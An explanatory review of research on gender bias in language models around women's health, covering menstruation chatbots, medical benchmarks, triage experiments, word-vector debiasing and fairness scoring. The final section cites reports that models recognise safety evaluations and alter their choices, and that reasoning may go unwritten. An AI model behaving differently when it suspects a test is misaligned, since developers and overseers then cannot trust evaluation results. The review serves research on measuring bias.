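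The type of answer matters too. A pain rating is a single number, and an injury such as a broken thigh bone leaves little room for the patient's sex to change it. A summary involves dozens of choices about what to include and how to phrase it, and a small bias can affect each of them. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same models the same pain cases and asking for both a rating and a full clinical note. If the ratings were equal but the notes used words such as "anxious" or "distressed" more often for women, the ratings alone would have missed a bias.

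Newer models may also be less biased, at least in their decisions about pain. Q-Pain tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 and found significant differences in treatment between groups defined by race and gender. Cameron Young and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases and found no effect of race or sex on pain ratings or opioid recommendations, and the models of 2026 gave similar results. Young and Matthews suggest that further training of chat models has removed the most direct form of this bias. But age can't explain Rickman's results, because Gemma showed larger differences than models five years older, and Llama 3, from the same year as Gemma, showed none. A hospital or council would have to test the model it uses on the task it uses it for.

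Tests that swap a patient's sex can only use symptoms that both women and men can have, so they leave out period pain, endometriosis and mood changes before a period, where a clinician is perhaps most likely to blame a woman's cycle. To study these, researchers could keep the patient female and change what the record contains. For example, they could give a model two accounts of a woman with chest pain and a racing heart, identical except that one adds that her period is due in two days. If the model suggested fewer heart tests for that account, it would be using her cycle to explain away her symptoms.

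## Chatbots that answer questions about menstruation

Researchers can't study period pain by swapping the gender in a prompt, so those who study menstruation ask models about it directly. Some have built chatbots to teach women about their cycles, and others have written test questions on women's health. They found that models lack some medical knowledge and sometimes repeat myths about menstrual blood. These studies didn't test whether chatbots blame women's complaints on hormones or mood, so that is still unclear.

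### Three faults that are easy to confuse

A woman might ask a chatbot about period pain that keeps her off work. One possible cause is endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside the womb. The table shows three ways the chatbot's answer could fail her.

| Fault | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The chatbot suggests a hot water bottle and doesn't mention endometriosis | Compare the answer with clinical guidance |
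| Stigma | The chatbot calls menstrual blood dirty, uses vague euphemisms or refuses to discuss it | Have people judge the wording |
| Attribution to hormones or mood | The chatbot suggests that she is just more sensitive at this time of the month | Keep the symptom the same and change her sex or the day of her cycle |

A woman could feel dismissed by any of these answers, but an answer can have one fault without the others. For example, a chatbot might respond to a woman's severe pain by telling her that hormones make everything feel worse and that she should be kind to herself. That answer is warm and open about menstruation, but it treats her pain as a mood.

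Many people who menstruate look for help on TikTok and YouTube because others dismiss their debilitating symptoms, according to *Large Language Models Reveal Menstruation Experiences and Needs on Social Media* (2025), a study from ETH Zurich. Disorders such as endometriosis often go undiagnosed for a long time. The study analysed comments on videos using Llama 3.1 and a program that groups texts by topic. The main topics included emotional support, educational guidance and validation from other people.

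These topics describe what commenters wanted, not how often anyone had dismissed a particular symptom. The study used Llama as a tool, so the results don't measure any of the three faults in a model. If Llama tended to treat pain as emotion, it could distort the analysis by counting a comment about unbearable cramps as a request for emotional support.

### What Snapchat's chatbot and ChatGPT told students in Lahore

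Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) held six workshops with 30 students at a public women's college in Lahore for *Designing Around Stigma*, a study of menstrual health education in Pakistan. The national curriculum leaves out sexual and reproductive health, so girls learn about it mostly from relatives, often in euphemisms. One student's relative had described menopause as the stage when women were "no longer excused from Salat (prayer)".

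Twenty-eight of the students knew My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat, and only two had used ChatGPT. Mobile companies in Pakistan sell cheap data packages that cover Snapchat and WhatsApp but not general web browsing. One student had mentioned a headache to My AI, and it told her to "sleep again". The reply was dismissive, but nothing in her account suggests that the chatbot connected the headache with her sex or her cycle.

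The researchers also tested ChatGPT on a local myth that menstrual blood is filthy and can stay in the body. Asked whether the filthy blood stays inside, ChatGPT once answered that the blood is usually clean and that no impurity remains. Another time it answered, "If filthy blood remains inside, it is important to consult a doctor".

The second answer combines missing knowledge with stigma, since it presents a myth as a medical possibility and repeats the insulting word. This is probably because chat models often accept the assumptions in a question.

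### A chatbot that retrieves a gynaecologist's answers

Shahnawaz and colleagues then built their own chatbot, which used GPT-4o and ran on WhatsApp. To make its answers more reliable, they used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages in a trusted collection and gives them to the model along with the user's question.

The collection began with common questions compiled by a senior gynaecologist in Pakistan. The researchers added questions and myths from the workshops, which had produced 47, and the gynaecologist checked and answered every one. The system works in four steps:

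1. A program splits the approved text into short passages and computes a vector for each, much as word vectors represent single words.
2. When a user sends a question, the program computes a vector for it too.
3. It finds the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's.
4. It adds those passages to the model's prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer.

A question about "dirty blood" should lead the program to the gynaecologist's answer about "filthy blood", even though the wording is different. Retrieval is a good remedy for missing knowledge because an expert can correct one entry without retraining the model. It can also reduce stigma if the approved text avoids insulting words and the model follows it.

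Retrieval would do less to stop a model from attributing a woman's reactions to hormones or mood. Even if a retrieved passage about PMS is accurate, the model can still apply it to a woman who is angry for another reason.

### Two weeks of questions from 13 women

Thirteen women aged 18 to 22 used the chatbot for two weeks and exchanged 403 messages with it. They asked about several subjects that hadn't come up in the workshops, including vaginal discharge, pregnancy and urinary infections. Most wrote in Roman Urdu (Urdu in the Latin alphabet) or mixed Urdu with English.

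The researchers and a doctor monitored the chats and saw no harmful or clinically inaccurate answers, but the trial was too small to rule out rare errors. When testers find no errors in n independent answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Even if all 403 messages had been answers, that upper limit would be about 0.7%.

#### Symptoms that relatives call normal

Shahnawaz and colleagues argue that the chatbot turned suffering that women had considered normal into a legitimate health concern. It often did this by introducing a medical term. When women asked about pain before or during their periods, for example, it told them about PMS.

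The clearest evidence comes from a woman who had heard that taking medicine during menstruation is harmful. After the chatbot told her it was safe, she took some for her cramps. "I had never taken medicine for period pain before," she told the researchers. She chose a medicine she already knew. Other participants checked the chatbot's answers on Google or with relatives. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many women would have changed their minds after reading a leaflet.

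Users given a medical term can also stop asking questions too early. PMS refers to symptoms before a period. Period pain is usually called dysmenorrhoea, and it can be a sign of endometriosis. Another user asked about a woman over 40 who had started bleeding again after nine or ten months without a period, and the chatbot mentioned perimenopause, the years leading up to menopause. That is a common explanation, but doctors sometimes need to rule out others. Whether such answers help depends on what else they include, such as advice on when to see a doctor.

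The women also asked the chatbot about the emotional effects of menstruation. Its replies to these questions might show whether it attributes moods to hormones too readily, but the researchers didn't analyse them separately.

#### Medicine that is "warm"

Many people in Pakistan classify foods and medicines as hot or cold according to their *taseer*, a quality they believe affects the body. They consider eggs and meat hot, for instance, and think these make bleeding heavier.

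One woman asked whether medicines from dental treatment could increase menstrual bleeding, and the chatbot replied that some drugs affect clotting. She then asked, "Is dental treatment medicine warm, that's why it causes bleeding?" The chatbot took "warm" literally and told her that medicines are not warm.

The answer was medically correct and polite but showed no knowledge of her culture. The researchers knew about the belief in hot and cold foods before they built the system because students had debated it in the workshops. Retrieval may have failed because a question about dental medicine doesn't closely resemble a passage about eggs. A better answer would have explained that people may call a medicine warm because they notice more bleeding, which is probably caused by the medicine's effect on clotting. Shahnawaz and colleagues recommend reading chat logs with clinicians to find such gaps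 and add explanations.

#### A chatbot that seemed to be a woman

The researchers didn't give the chatbot a gender, but Urdu verbs can show whether the speaker is male or female. When the chatbot wrote "karungi", the feminine form of "I will do", one participant concluded that it was female. She had hesitated to ask personal questions, but after that she asked them freely. Another participant said her questions would depend on the gender of whoever read the chats.

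Religious norms of modesty and a strong preference in Pakistan for female gynaecologists help explain this. A user who thinks she is writing to a man may leave out a symptom and get worse advice. But several of the 13 women called the chatbot a machine or a robot, and a trial this small can't show how common either view is.

Shahnawaz and colleagues suggest presenting menstruation chatbots as female, but warn that users may then rely on them too much. GPT-4o's choice of a feminine verb may reflect a stereotype, since the instructions asked for a friendly and supportive helper. Researchers could check this by giving GPT-4o the same instructions for a chatbot about car repairs.

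### A model trained on menstrual health questions

In *Menstrual Health Education Using a Specialized Large Language Model in India* (2025), Adhikary, Motiyani and colleagues considered retrieval but chose fine-tuning because they worried that retrieval might not find culturally suitable text. Their model, MenstLLaMA, is a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

The training data contained 23,820 pairs of questions and answers, but only 1,985 were original. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro generated about two thirds of those from medical documents, and experts checked them. GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the questions, for example from the viewpoint of a man or a rural woman. It turned a plain question about cooking during a period into a story about a mother's scolding that ended, "Is it a sin to cook during this phase?" These variations prepare the model for real questions, but any stereotypes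 in the older models could also have entered the data.

#### How close the answers were to the experts'

Medical professionals wrote 200 test questions and answered them from their own experience. The researchers compared each model's answers with these, mainly using BERTScore. It matches every word in one answer to the most similar word in the other, using the cosine similarity of their vectors. P is the average for the words in the model's answer, and R is the average for the words in the expert's:

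BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

BLEU and ROUGE-L count only exact word matches, while METEOR also counts synonyms. The table shows results for seven models. Only Mistral's prompt included example answers.

| Model | BERTScore | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MenstLLaMA | 0.911 | 0.059 | 0.290 | 0.224 |
| Mistral, with two examples | 0.907 | 0.054 | 0.296 | 0.180 |
| GPT-4o | 0.896 | 0.052 | 0.256 | 0.253 |
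| Claude 3 | 0.888 | 0.054 | 0.321 | 0.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.887 | 0.034 | 0.210 | 0.215 |
| Llama 3 | 0.881 | 0.046 | 0.293 | 0.201 |
| GPT-2 | 0.874 | 0.045 | 0.219 | 0.219 |

MenstLLaMA had the highest BERTScore and BLEU, but these scores are weak evidence of medical accuracy. GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggles to hold a conversation, came within 0.022 of GPT-4o on BERTScore. GPT-2 scored 0.888 with one example in its prompt, the same as Claude 3 with none. BERTScore can also miss a dangerous mistake, because "safe" and "unsafe" appear in similar contexts and so may have similar vectors.

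Giving Mistral two examples raised its score from 0.888 to 0.907, which closed most of the gap with MenstLLaMA. Much of the benefit of fine-tuning may therefore have come from learning the style of a short medical answer.

#### What clinicians and users thought

Six people with clinical training, three of them still medical trainees, compared answers from four models with answers written by experts, without knowing which was which. Adhikary and colleagues report that MenstLLaMA did best, averaging 4.00 out of 5 for correctness, but they don't give the other models' ratings.

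Twelve doctors and medical trainees also tried the model as a chatbot and rated its correctness 3.5, while 200 volunteers who tried it gave it 4.1. The volunteers may have rated it higher because most people can't recognise a medical error in a fluent answer. In one case the model cited outdated guidelines on iron supplements. With retrieval, developers could fix this by replacing a document.

The volunteers rated the chatbot's tone 4.6, but this rating measured politeness and empathy, and a polite answer can still be stigmatising or blame hormones. The evaluation therefore covered knowledge and part of what makes an answer stigmatising, but not whether answers blamed hormones. Only 10 of the volunteers lived in rural areas, where the researchers consider stigma and misinformation especially common.

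Zaman (2026) describes a later chatbot that retrieves both clinical knowledge and women's own accounts. People who completed the study rated it highly for empathy and trust, but the ratings don't include the views of those who dropped out. Personal accounts could help a chatbot recognise pain that others have dismissed, though they could also introduce myths that a gynaecologist would have removed.

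### Benchmarks of medical knowledge

*A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 general models on women's health more broadly. Seventeen experts wrote 345 questions and sent each to one of the models, which answered 72% correctly. The researchers kept the 96 questions that had produced an error and put them to all 13 models.

On average, the models failed about 60% of these questions. The best, GPT-5, failed 46.9%, and the worst, Ministral-8B, failed 72.9%. The table shows the breakdown by specialty.

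| Specialty | Questions | Failure rate across models |
|---|---|---|
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 41 | 56.7% |
| Primary care | 17 | 57.5% |
| Emergency medicine | 24 | 59.9% |
| Oncology | 11 | 67.8% |
| Neurology | 3 | 76.9% |

The models did slightly better in obstetrics and gynaecology than elsewhere, although there is no separate figure for menstruation. The 60% failure rate is too high for ordinary questions, because the test included only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. It could also be too low for the test questions themselves, because the evaluator counted an answer as wrong only if it repeated the original error, so answers with new mistakes passed.

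*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models on 47 other scenarios. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 72.1% overall and 63.0% on endometriosis. GPT-5.4 came third overall, but 47.5% of its answers contained unsafe advice or left out something necessary for safety. Companies have since released newer models.

*WHBench* also comes closest to measuring stigma, with a criterion for inclusive language and avoiding bias. The models passed it in 78.0% to 92.9% of their answers. But language models did the grading, and their judgements on equity, the category that includes this criterion, were unreliable. The two graders agreed 91.7% of the time, but a standard measure called kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.153:

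kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply that the graders would have agreed about 90% of the time by chance, simply because both usually gave the same verdict.

The Eve Appeal's *ChatGPT missing gynaecological cancers when asked about ‘red-flag’ symptoms* (2026) describes 25 scenarios in which the British charity's testers posed as patients. When they described bloating lasting more than three weeks, ChatGPT recommended seeing a doctor but kept offering advice on diet and irritable bowel syndrome. It never mentioned ovarian cancer, even after the testers said that a change of diet hadn't helped. ChatGPT didn't blame the bloating on hormones or mood, so this is a gap in knowledge, or a failure to use it, rather than a stereotype.

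The charity also commissioned a survey of over 2,000 women in the UK. Nine per cent of those who had experienced gynaecological problems had asked an AI chatbot for help, and 24% of this group felt reassured that they didn't need to worry. The survey can't show how many had a reason to worry.

### Blaming hormones or mood

A brief search in December 2026 found no published test of whether chatbots wrongly attribute women's complaints to hormones, menstruation or mood. *WHBench* includes a question about the difference between PMS and PMDD, but a model can answer it correctly and still suggest PMS whenever a woman says she is angry.

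The closest test examined a different kind of attribution. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same account of a constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, changing only the patient's age and gender. The table shows how often each model sent the patient to an emergency room in 30 attempts.

| Model | Man, 25 | Woman, 25 | Man, 38 | Woman, 38 |
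|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67% | 7% | 93% | 73% |

The gap for Claude at age 25 was 29 attempts against 2, far too large to be random variation between runs. At 65, each model treated women and men identically. But all the attempts used the same description of the symptoms, so the results may not apply to other illnesses or even to other wordings.

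Wong argues that the models sent fewer young women to the emergency room because they attributed the symptoms to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure around the brain with no known cause. The condition mostly affects women of childbearing age, so suggesting it was reasonable. But it can also cause permanent vision loss, so Wong considers the symptoms urgent in either sex.

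The diagnosis doesn't fully explain the gap. Gemini also gave the same diagnosis to 77% of the 25-year-old men, and Claude gave it to most of the 38-year-old women but sent all of them to the emergency room. Wong also didn't ask clinicians what the right decision was. Many of the answers that recommended women see a doctor by appointment described the appointment as urgent.

The experiment shows that a true fact about women can lead a model to treat a woman's symptoms as less serious. A model might make the same mistake with PMS, which is also common and usually less urgent than the other possible causes, but Wong didn't test this.

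Researchers could test a chatbot for stereotypes about premenstrual dysphoric disorder (PMDD) by giving it mood diaries from two women. Both diaries cover two months and contain the same number of bad days. In the first, the bad days fall in the week before each period and end soon after bleeding starts. In the second, they are scattered across the month. A chatbot that suggests PMDD for both women is applying a stereotype to the second. If it suggests PMDD for neither, it lacks knowledge that could help the first.

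## Removing a stereotype while keeping facts about bodies

Training a chatbot not to blame women's moods on their cycles could also stop it from suggesting premenstrual dysphoric disorder (PMDD) to a woman who has it. Researchers faced a similar problem earlier with word vectors, when they had to choose which words should keep their link with gender.

### Subtracting gender from word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) proposed the first well-known remedy in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They used word vectors of 300 numbers each, computed from Google News articles, in which the difference between "man" and "woman" was similar to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". They wanted to remove links like this one but keep the link between "woman" and "queen".

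They started with ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John", and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The ten differences don't match exactly, partly because some words have other meanings ("man" can also mean people in general). They therefore used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the one direction that best accounts for all ten. This gender direction, g, has a length of 1.

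To make a word neutral, they subtracted the part of its vector w that lies along g:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

Here w · g measures how far the word leans towards one gender. The division restores the vector's length to 1.

In an invented example, each word has only two numbers. The first represents gender, with positive values for female, and the second represents everything else. The gender direction is then (1, 0).

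| Word | Vector before | Vector after |
|---|---|---|
| emotional | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| she | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| he | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

For "emotional", w · g is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), and dividing by its length, 0.8, gives (0, 1). Before the change, the cosine of "emotional" was 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he". Afterwards, both cosines are 0.6.

The two cosines are equal because "she" and "he" differ only in their first number in this example. Real pairs also differ in other ways, so the researchers added a step that makes chosen pairs differ only along g. This step can erase useful distinctions, such as the legal sense of "grandfather" (as in "to grandfather a regulation") that "grandmother" lacks.

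To test the method, Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program find 150 pairs of words that differed in the same way as "she" and "he". Ten people judged each pair, and most of them saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the pairs from the original vectors and 6% of the pairs from the new ones. The new vectors did about as well as the original ones on standard tests of word meaning.

One of the original pairs was "hysterical" for women and "comical" for men. Only two of the ten judges called it a stereotype, perhaps because "hysterical" can also mean very funny. The pair is not in the list from the new vectors.

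The method was almost certain to do well on this test because it removes gender differences between neutral words, so two of them can't form a pair like "she" and "he". All nine remaining stereotyped pairs contain at least one word that the researchers had deliberately left gendered, such as "ballerina" or "maid".

### The words that kept their gender

To decide which words to leave alone, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female" and "husband". They reviewed the results by hand and kept 218 words they considered gendered by definition. A program used these as examples to find more, for a total of 6,449 in the full vocabulary of three million words and phrases.

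The 218 words include "uterus", "menopause", "estrogen", "testosterone", "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer". The researchers saw these words' links to gender as part of their meaning, and they wanted the vectors to stay useful for tasks such as web search. The judges mostly agreed. All ten accepted matching "she" with ovarian cancer and "he" with prostate cancer, and nine accepted estrogen and testosterone, although two called that pair a stereotype.

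Hafner and colleagues object that this choice implies that nobody with ovaries is a "he" and nobody with a prostate is a "she". This objection is part of their wider argument against defining gender by sex characteristics. Bolukbasi and colleagues themselves point out that men have some oestrogen, and call the choice of words subjective.

The objection is stronger for word vectors than for chat models. A word has the same vector everywhere, so the vector for "ovarian cancer" can't change when a medical record says the patient is a transgender man. A chat model, like the one that gave a transgender man correct advice about cervical screening, can take the record into account. Making "ovarian cancer" neutral would not be a good solution, because a search program would lose information that applies to most patients.

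The list also missed some words about women's bodies. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for the words with the strongest gender associations among those the method treated as neutral. Their top five for women included "breastfeeding" and "mums". The method had therefore removed the female part of "breastfeeding" while keeping it in "diva", and had treated "mums" as neutral but "moms" as female. Anyone who uses a list of words to separate facts from stereotypes will probably make some mistakes like these.

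### What the subtraction left behind

Gonen and Goldberg also found that much of the information meant to be removed was still there. They took the 500 most female and 500 most male of the supposedly neutral words, as measured in the original vectors. A program then sorted the new vectors into two groups by similarity, without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original vectors and about 50% for random sorting.

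In another test, researchers trained a program to recognise the original gender of 1,000 words and tried it on 4,000 others. It was right for 98.25% of them before the subtraction and 88.88% after. A rival method, which gathers gender into the last number of each vector so that users can delete it, did no better overall. With this method, the groups matched gender 85.6% of the time, and the trained program was right for 96.53% of words.

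The information survives because the subtraction changes a word's position relative to "she" and "he" but has little effect on its position relative to other words. Suppose each word in the invented example has a third number, so that "emotional" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "weepy" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Their cosine is 0.87. Removing the gender part turns them into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), and the cosine only falls to 0.80. In the real vectors, "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver" after the subtraction. A program that screens job applications could therefore still favour men by favouring words typical of men's applications.

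These percentages reflect facts as well as stereotypes, because a program that recognises "breastfeeding" as female has recovered a fact. Gonen and Goldberg also chose the most strongly gendered words, which are the easiest to recover, and they did not examine emotion words separately. Their best evidence that a stereotype survived comes from WEAT, the association test described earlier. Women's names were still closer to family words, and men's names to career words, by far more than chance would explain.

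### Chat models that pass explicit tests

Hafner argues that further training may hide a chat model's associations in a similar way. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with explicit questions about groups, and GPT-4 did very well on them. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, it answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information. It also wrote about different groups with similar levels of emotion.

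The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words with groups. They gave each model a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and told it to write one label after each word. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), gives the score, which for school subjects would be:

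bias = (humanities words given to "girl" / all words given to "girl") + (science words given to "boy" / all words given to "boy") − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no preference. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned "girl" five humanities subjects along with biology and chemistry. It assigned "boy" five science subjects along with philosophy and history. This answer's score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

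In a second test, models made decisions. For example, a model wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly disagrees with the statement that women are bad at managing people.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes, using more than 33,000 prompts. The models showed bias on 19 of the 21 in each test, although the bias was weaker in decisions than in word lists. Larger models tended to have stronger word associations. They refused about 20% of the decisions but none of the word lists, perhaps because a word list looks harmless.

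None of the 21 stereotypes concerns women's emotions or reproductive biology. The gender tests covered science, careers, power and sexual orientation. The health tests compared groups such as people with and without a disability or a mental illness, not women and men. The closest result is that models tended to link women with words for powerlessness. This fits Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' argument about women's agency, but it doesn't show which emotions the models would choose.

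Researchers could easily run the test with "tearful" and "moody" against "logical" and "calm". The result would need careful reading, because the instructions force a choice for every word, as in the task where models had to guess a patient's sex. The score also treats every association as bias. If the words were "ovary" and "uterus" against "prostate" and "testicle", a model that got basic anatomy right would score 1.

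Other evidence suggests that removing open bias can leave hidden bias in place. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Zhao and colleagues, who found that methods for reducing explicit bias may not affect implicit associations. Hafner and colleagues cite Hofmann and colleagues, who found that such methods reduced openly racist stereotypes but worsened prejudice against speakers of a dialect. Whether the same happens with stereotypes about hormones is unknown.

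### When equal treatment is the mistake

A developer could respond by training or instructing a model to ignore gender. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this also causes errors, such as Claude's answer that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups alike.

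They built eight new sets of multiple-choice questions, each with 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer depends on the group. For instance, a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for an applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap. In the other half, the right answer is that the groups don't differ. Four sets test facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation, and four test values, such as whether an insult does more harm to one group than to another.

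The researchers calculated two scores:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

A is the number of times the model correctly identifies a real difference, B is the number of times it picks the wrong group, and C is the number of times it misses the difference. D and E count the times it picks one group or the other when there is no difference. Suppose a model correctly identifies 600 of 1,000 real differences and picks a group on 200 questions where there is no difference. Its DiffAware score is 600/1,000, or 0.60, and its CtxtAware score is 600/800, or 0.75. Random guessing would give about 0.33 on both.

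Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on the older fairness tests, where 1 is perfect, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Across ten models, the more capable ones scored better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Making models more capable may therefore help them avoid inventing differences without helping them recognise real ones.

Wang and colleagues then tried four common prompts for reducing bias on three of the larger models. One asks the model to "ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". The prompts lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. The drop was much larger for questions about values, but it also occurred for questions about facts. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might answer "neither sex" after such a prompt. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

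Herbert and colleagues tried giving Mistral an instruction and fine-tuning it on gender-swapped pairs. Either method could have had this side effect too, and their equal-split standard would not detect it.

The results come from models available in late 2024. The questions leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently, and the scores combine gender with race, religion and other traits. The results show that a general instruction to be fair can make a model deny a true difference, but not how often this happens with questions about women's health.

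### A question about mood before a period

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot, "I feel low and snap at people in the week before my period. Is it hormones?" She asked about hormones herself, so an answer that leaves them out to avoid stereotyping would be useless.

If a woman asks a language model whether her low mood could be linked to her menstrual cycle, a good answer would say that it could be, without implying that every woman's mood follows her cycle. It would mention premenstrual dysphoric disorder (PMDD) and suggest that she rate her mood every day for two cycles, then show the record to a doctor if the bad days keep returning before her period. It should also say that something else, such as depression, could be the cause.

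Now suppose she writes only that she is furious because her manager gave her project to someone else. The chatbot knows that she is a woman and nothing about her cycle. A rough calculation shows why it shouldn't guess. The week before a period is a quarter of a 28-day cycle. Assume, generously, that a woman is twice as likely to be upset on a day in that week as on any other day. The share of her upset days that fall in that week is:

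(0.25 × 2) / (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1) = 0.40

Sixty per cent of her upset days would still fall in the other three weeks. Half of the upset days in the premenstrual week would have happened anyway, so the cycle would account for only 20% of the total. Even 20% is probably too high for most women, because Pletzer and colleagues found small changes in daily records. The calculation also leaves out women who don't have periods because of pregnancy, menopause or contraception.

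The answer is different for a woman whose own records show a strong pattern. If she were ten times as likely to be upset on a day in that week as on other days, the week would contain 77% of her upset days. A model should give much more weight to what a woman reports about her own cycle than to an average for women.

| Message from a woman | What a good answer does about her cycle |
|---|---|
| "I feel low every month before my period" | Explains what is known and how to track it |
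| "I've felt low for weeks and don't know why" | May ask whether the low days follow a pattern, along with questions about sleep, health and stress |
| "I'm furious that my manager gave my project away" | Doesn't mention it |
| "My period is due tomorrow and I'm furious with my manager. Am I overreacting?" | Considers what the manager did, and explains that a period can intensify a feeling without making the complaint unreasonable |

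The second message is the hardest. Asking about a monthly pattern could help a woman with undiagnosed PMDD, but a chatbot that asked only about that would treat her cycle as the default explanation. A man who sent the same message should get the same questions except the one about a monthly pattern. A gender swap test would count this difference as bias, so researchers would need clinicians to decide in advance which differences are correct.

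Researchers could adapt the two scores from Wang and colleagues to such messages. In the invented results below, a model answers 100 messages in which the cycle is relevant and 100 in which it isn't. DiffAware is the share of relevant messages for which the model mentions the cycle. CtxtAware is the share of its mentions of the cycle that come in answers to relevant messages.

| Instruction to the model | Raises the cycle when relevant | Raises it when irrelevant | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
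|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Ignore the user's sex | 40 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The instruction would reduce irrelevant mentions from 60 to 5, but the number of women who needed information about their cycle and didn't receive it would rise from 5 to 60. A developer who counted only the irrelevant mentions would conclude that the instruction had worked. Neither score measures accuracy, so clinicians would also have to check whether the answers were correct.

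Wang and colleagues suggest using retrieval to improve answers to factual questions. This would probably help more with the question about low mood before a period than with the complaint about the manager.

### Developers' own tests

Developers publish some of their safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "bias and integrity" among the areas covered by its standard safety evaluations. Its summary describes the results as mixed compared with the earlier Claude Mythos 5. That assessment covers several subjects, including users' wellbeing, so it doesn't show whether gender bias rose or fell. A brief search in December 2026 found no developer's test specifically about women's emotions or reproductive biology.

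Even a test on the right subject could give a flattering result if the model recognised it as a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from an automated audit of its models' behaviour. Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The audit was not about gender, and cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the model's behaviour changes as a result. But a question that asks whether women are irrational before their periods is much easier to recognise as a test of bias than a task that mentions a woman's cycle only in passing, like the scene with the late delivery suggested earlier.

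A model's written reasoning may also not show whether the model used a woman's sex to reach a conclusion. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, also writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If the same is true of stereotypes, a model trained to answer questions about premenstrual mood well could still describe a woman as emotional when it summarises her care record. Lindsey's remark is about alignment training in general, so researchers would have to test whether it applies to stereotypes.

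To test whether training removes the stereotype across different tasks, a developer could train one copy of a model on questions and answers about mood and the menstrual cycle, including cases where the cycle matters and cases where it doesn't. The developer would then compare it with a copy without this training on other tasks, such as writing a story, summarising a medical record and judging a dispute at work. If the trained copy improved only on questions like those in its training, the stereotype would remain in its other answers.
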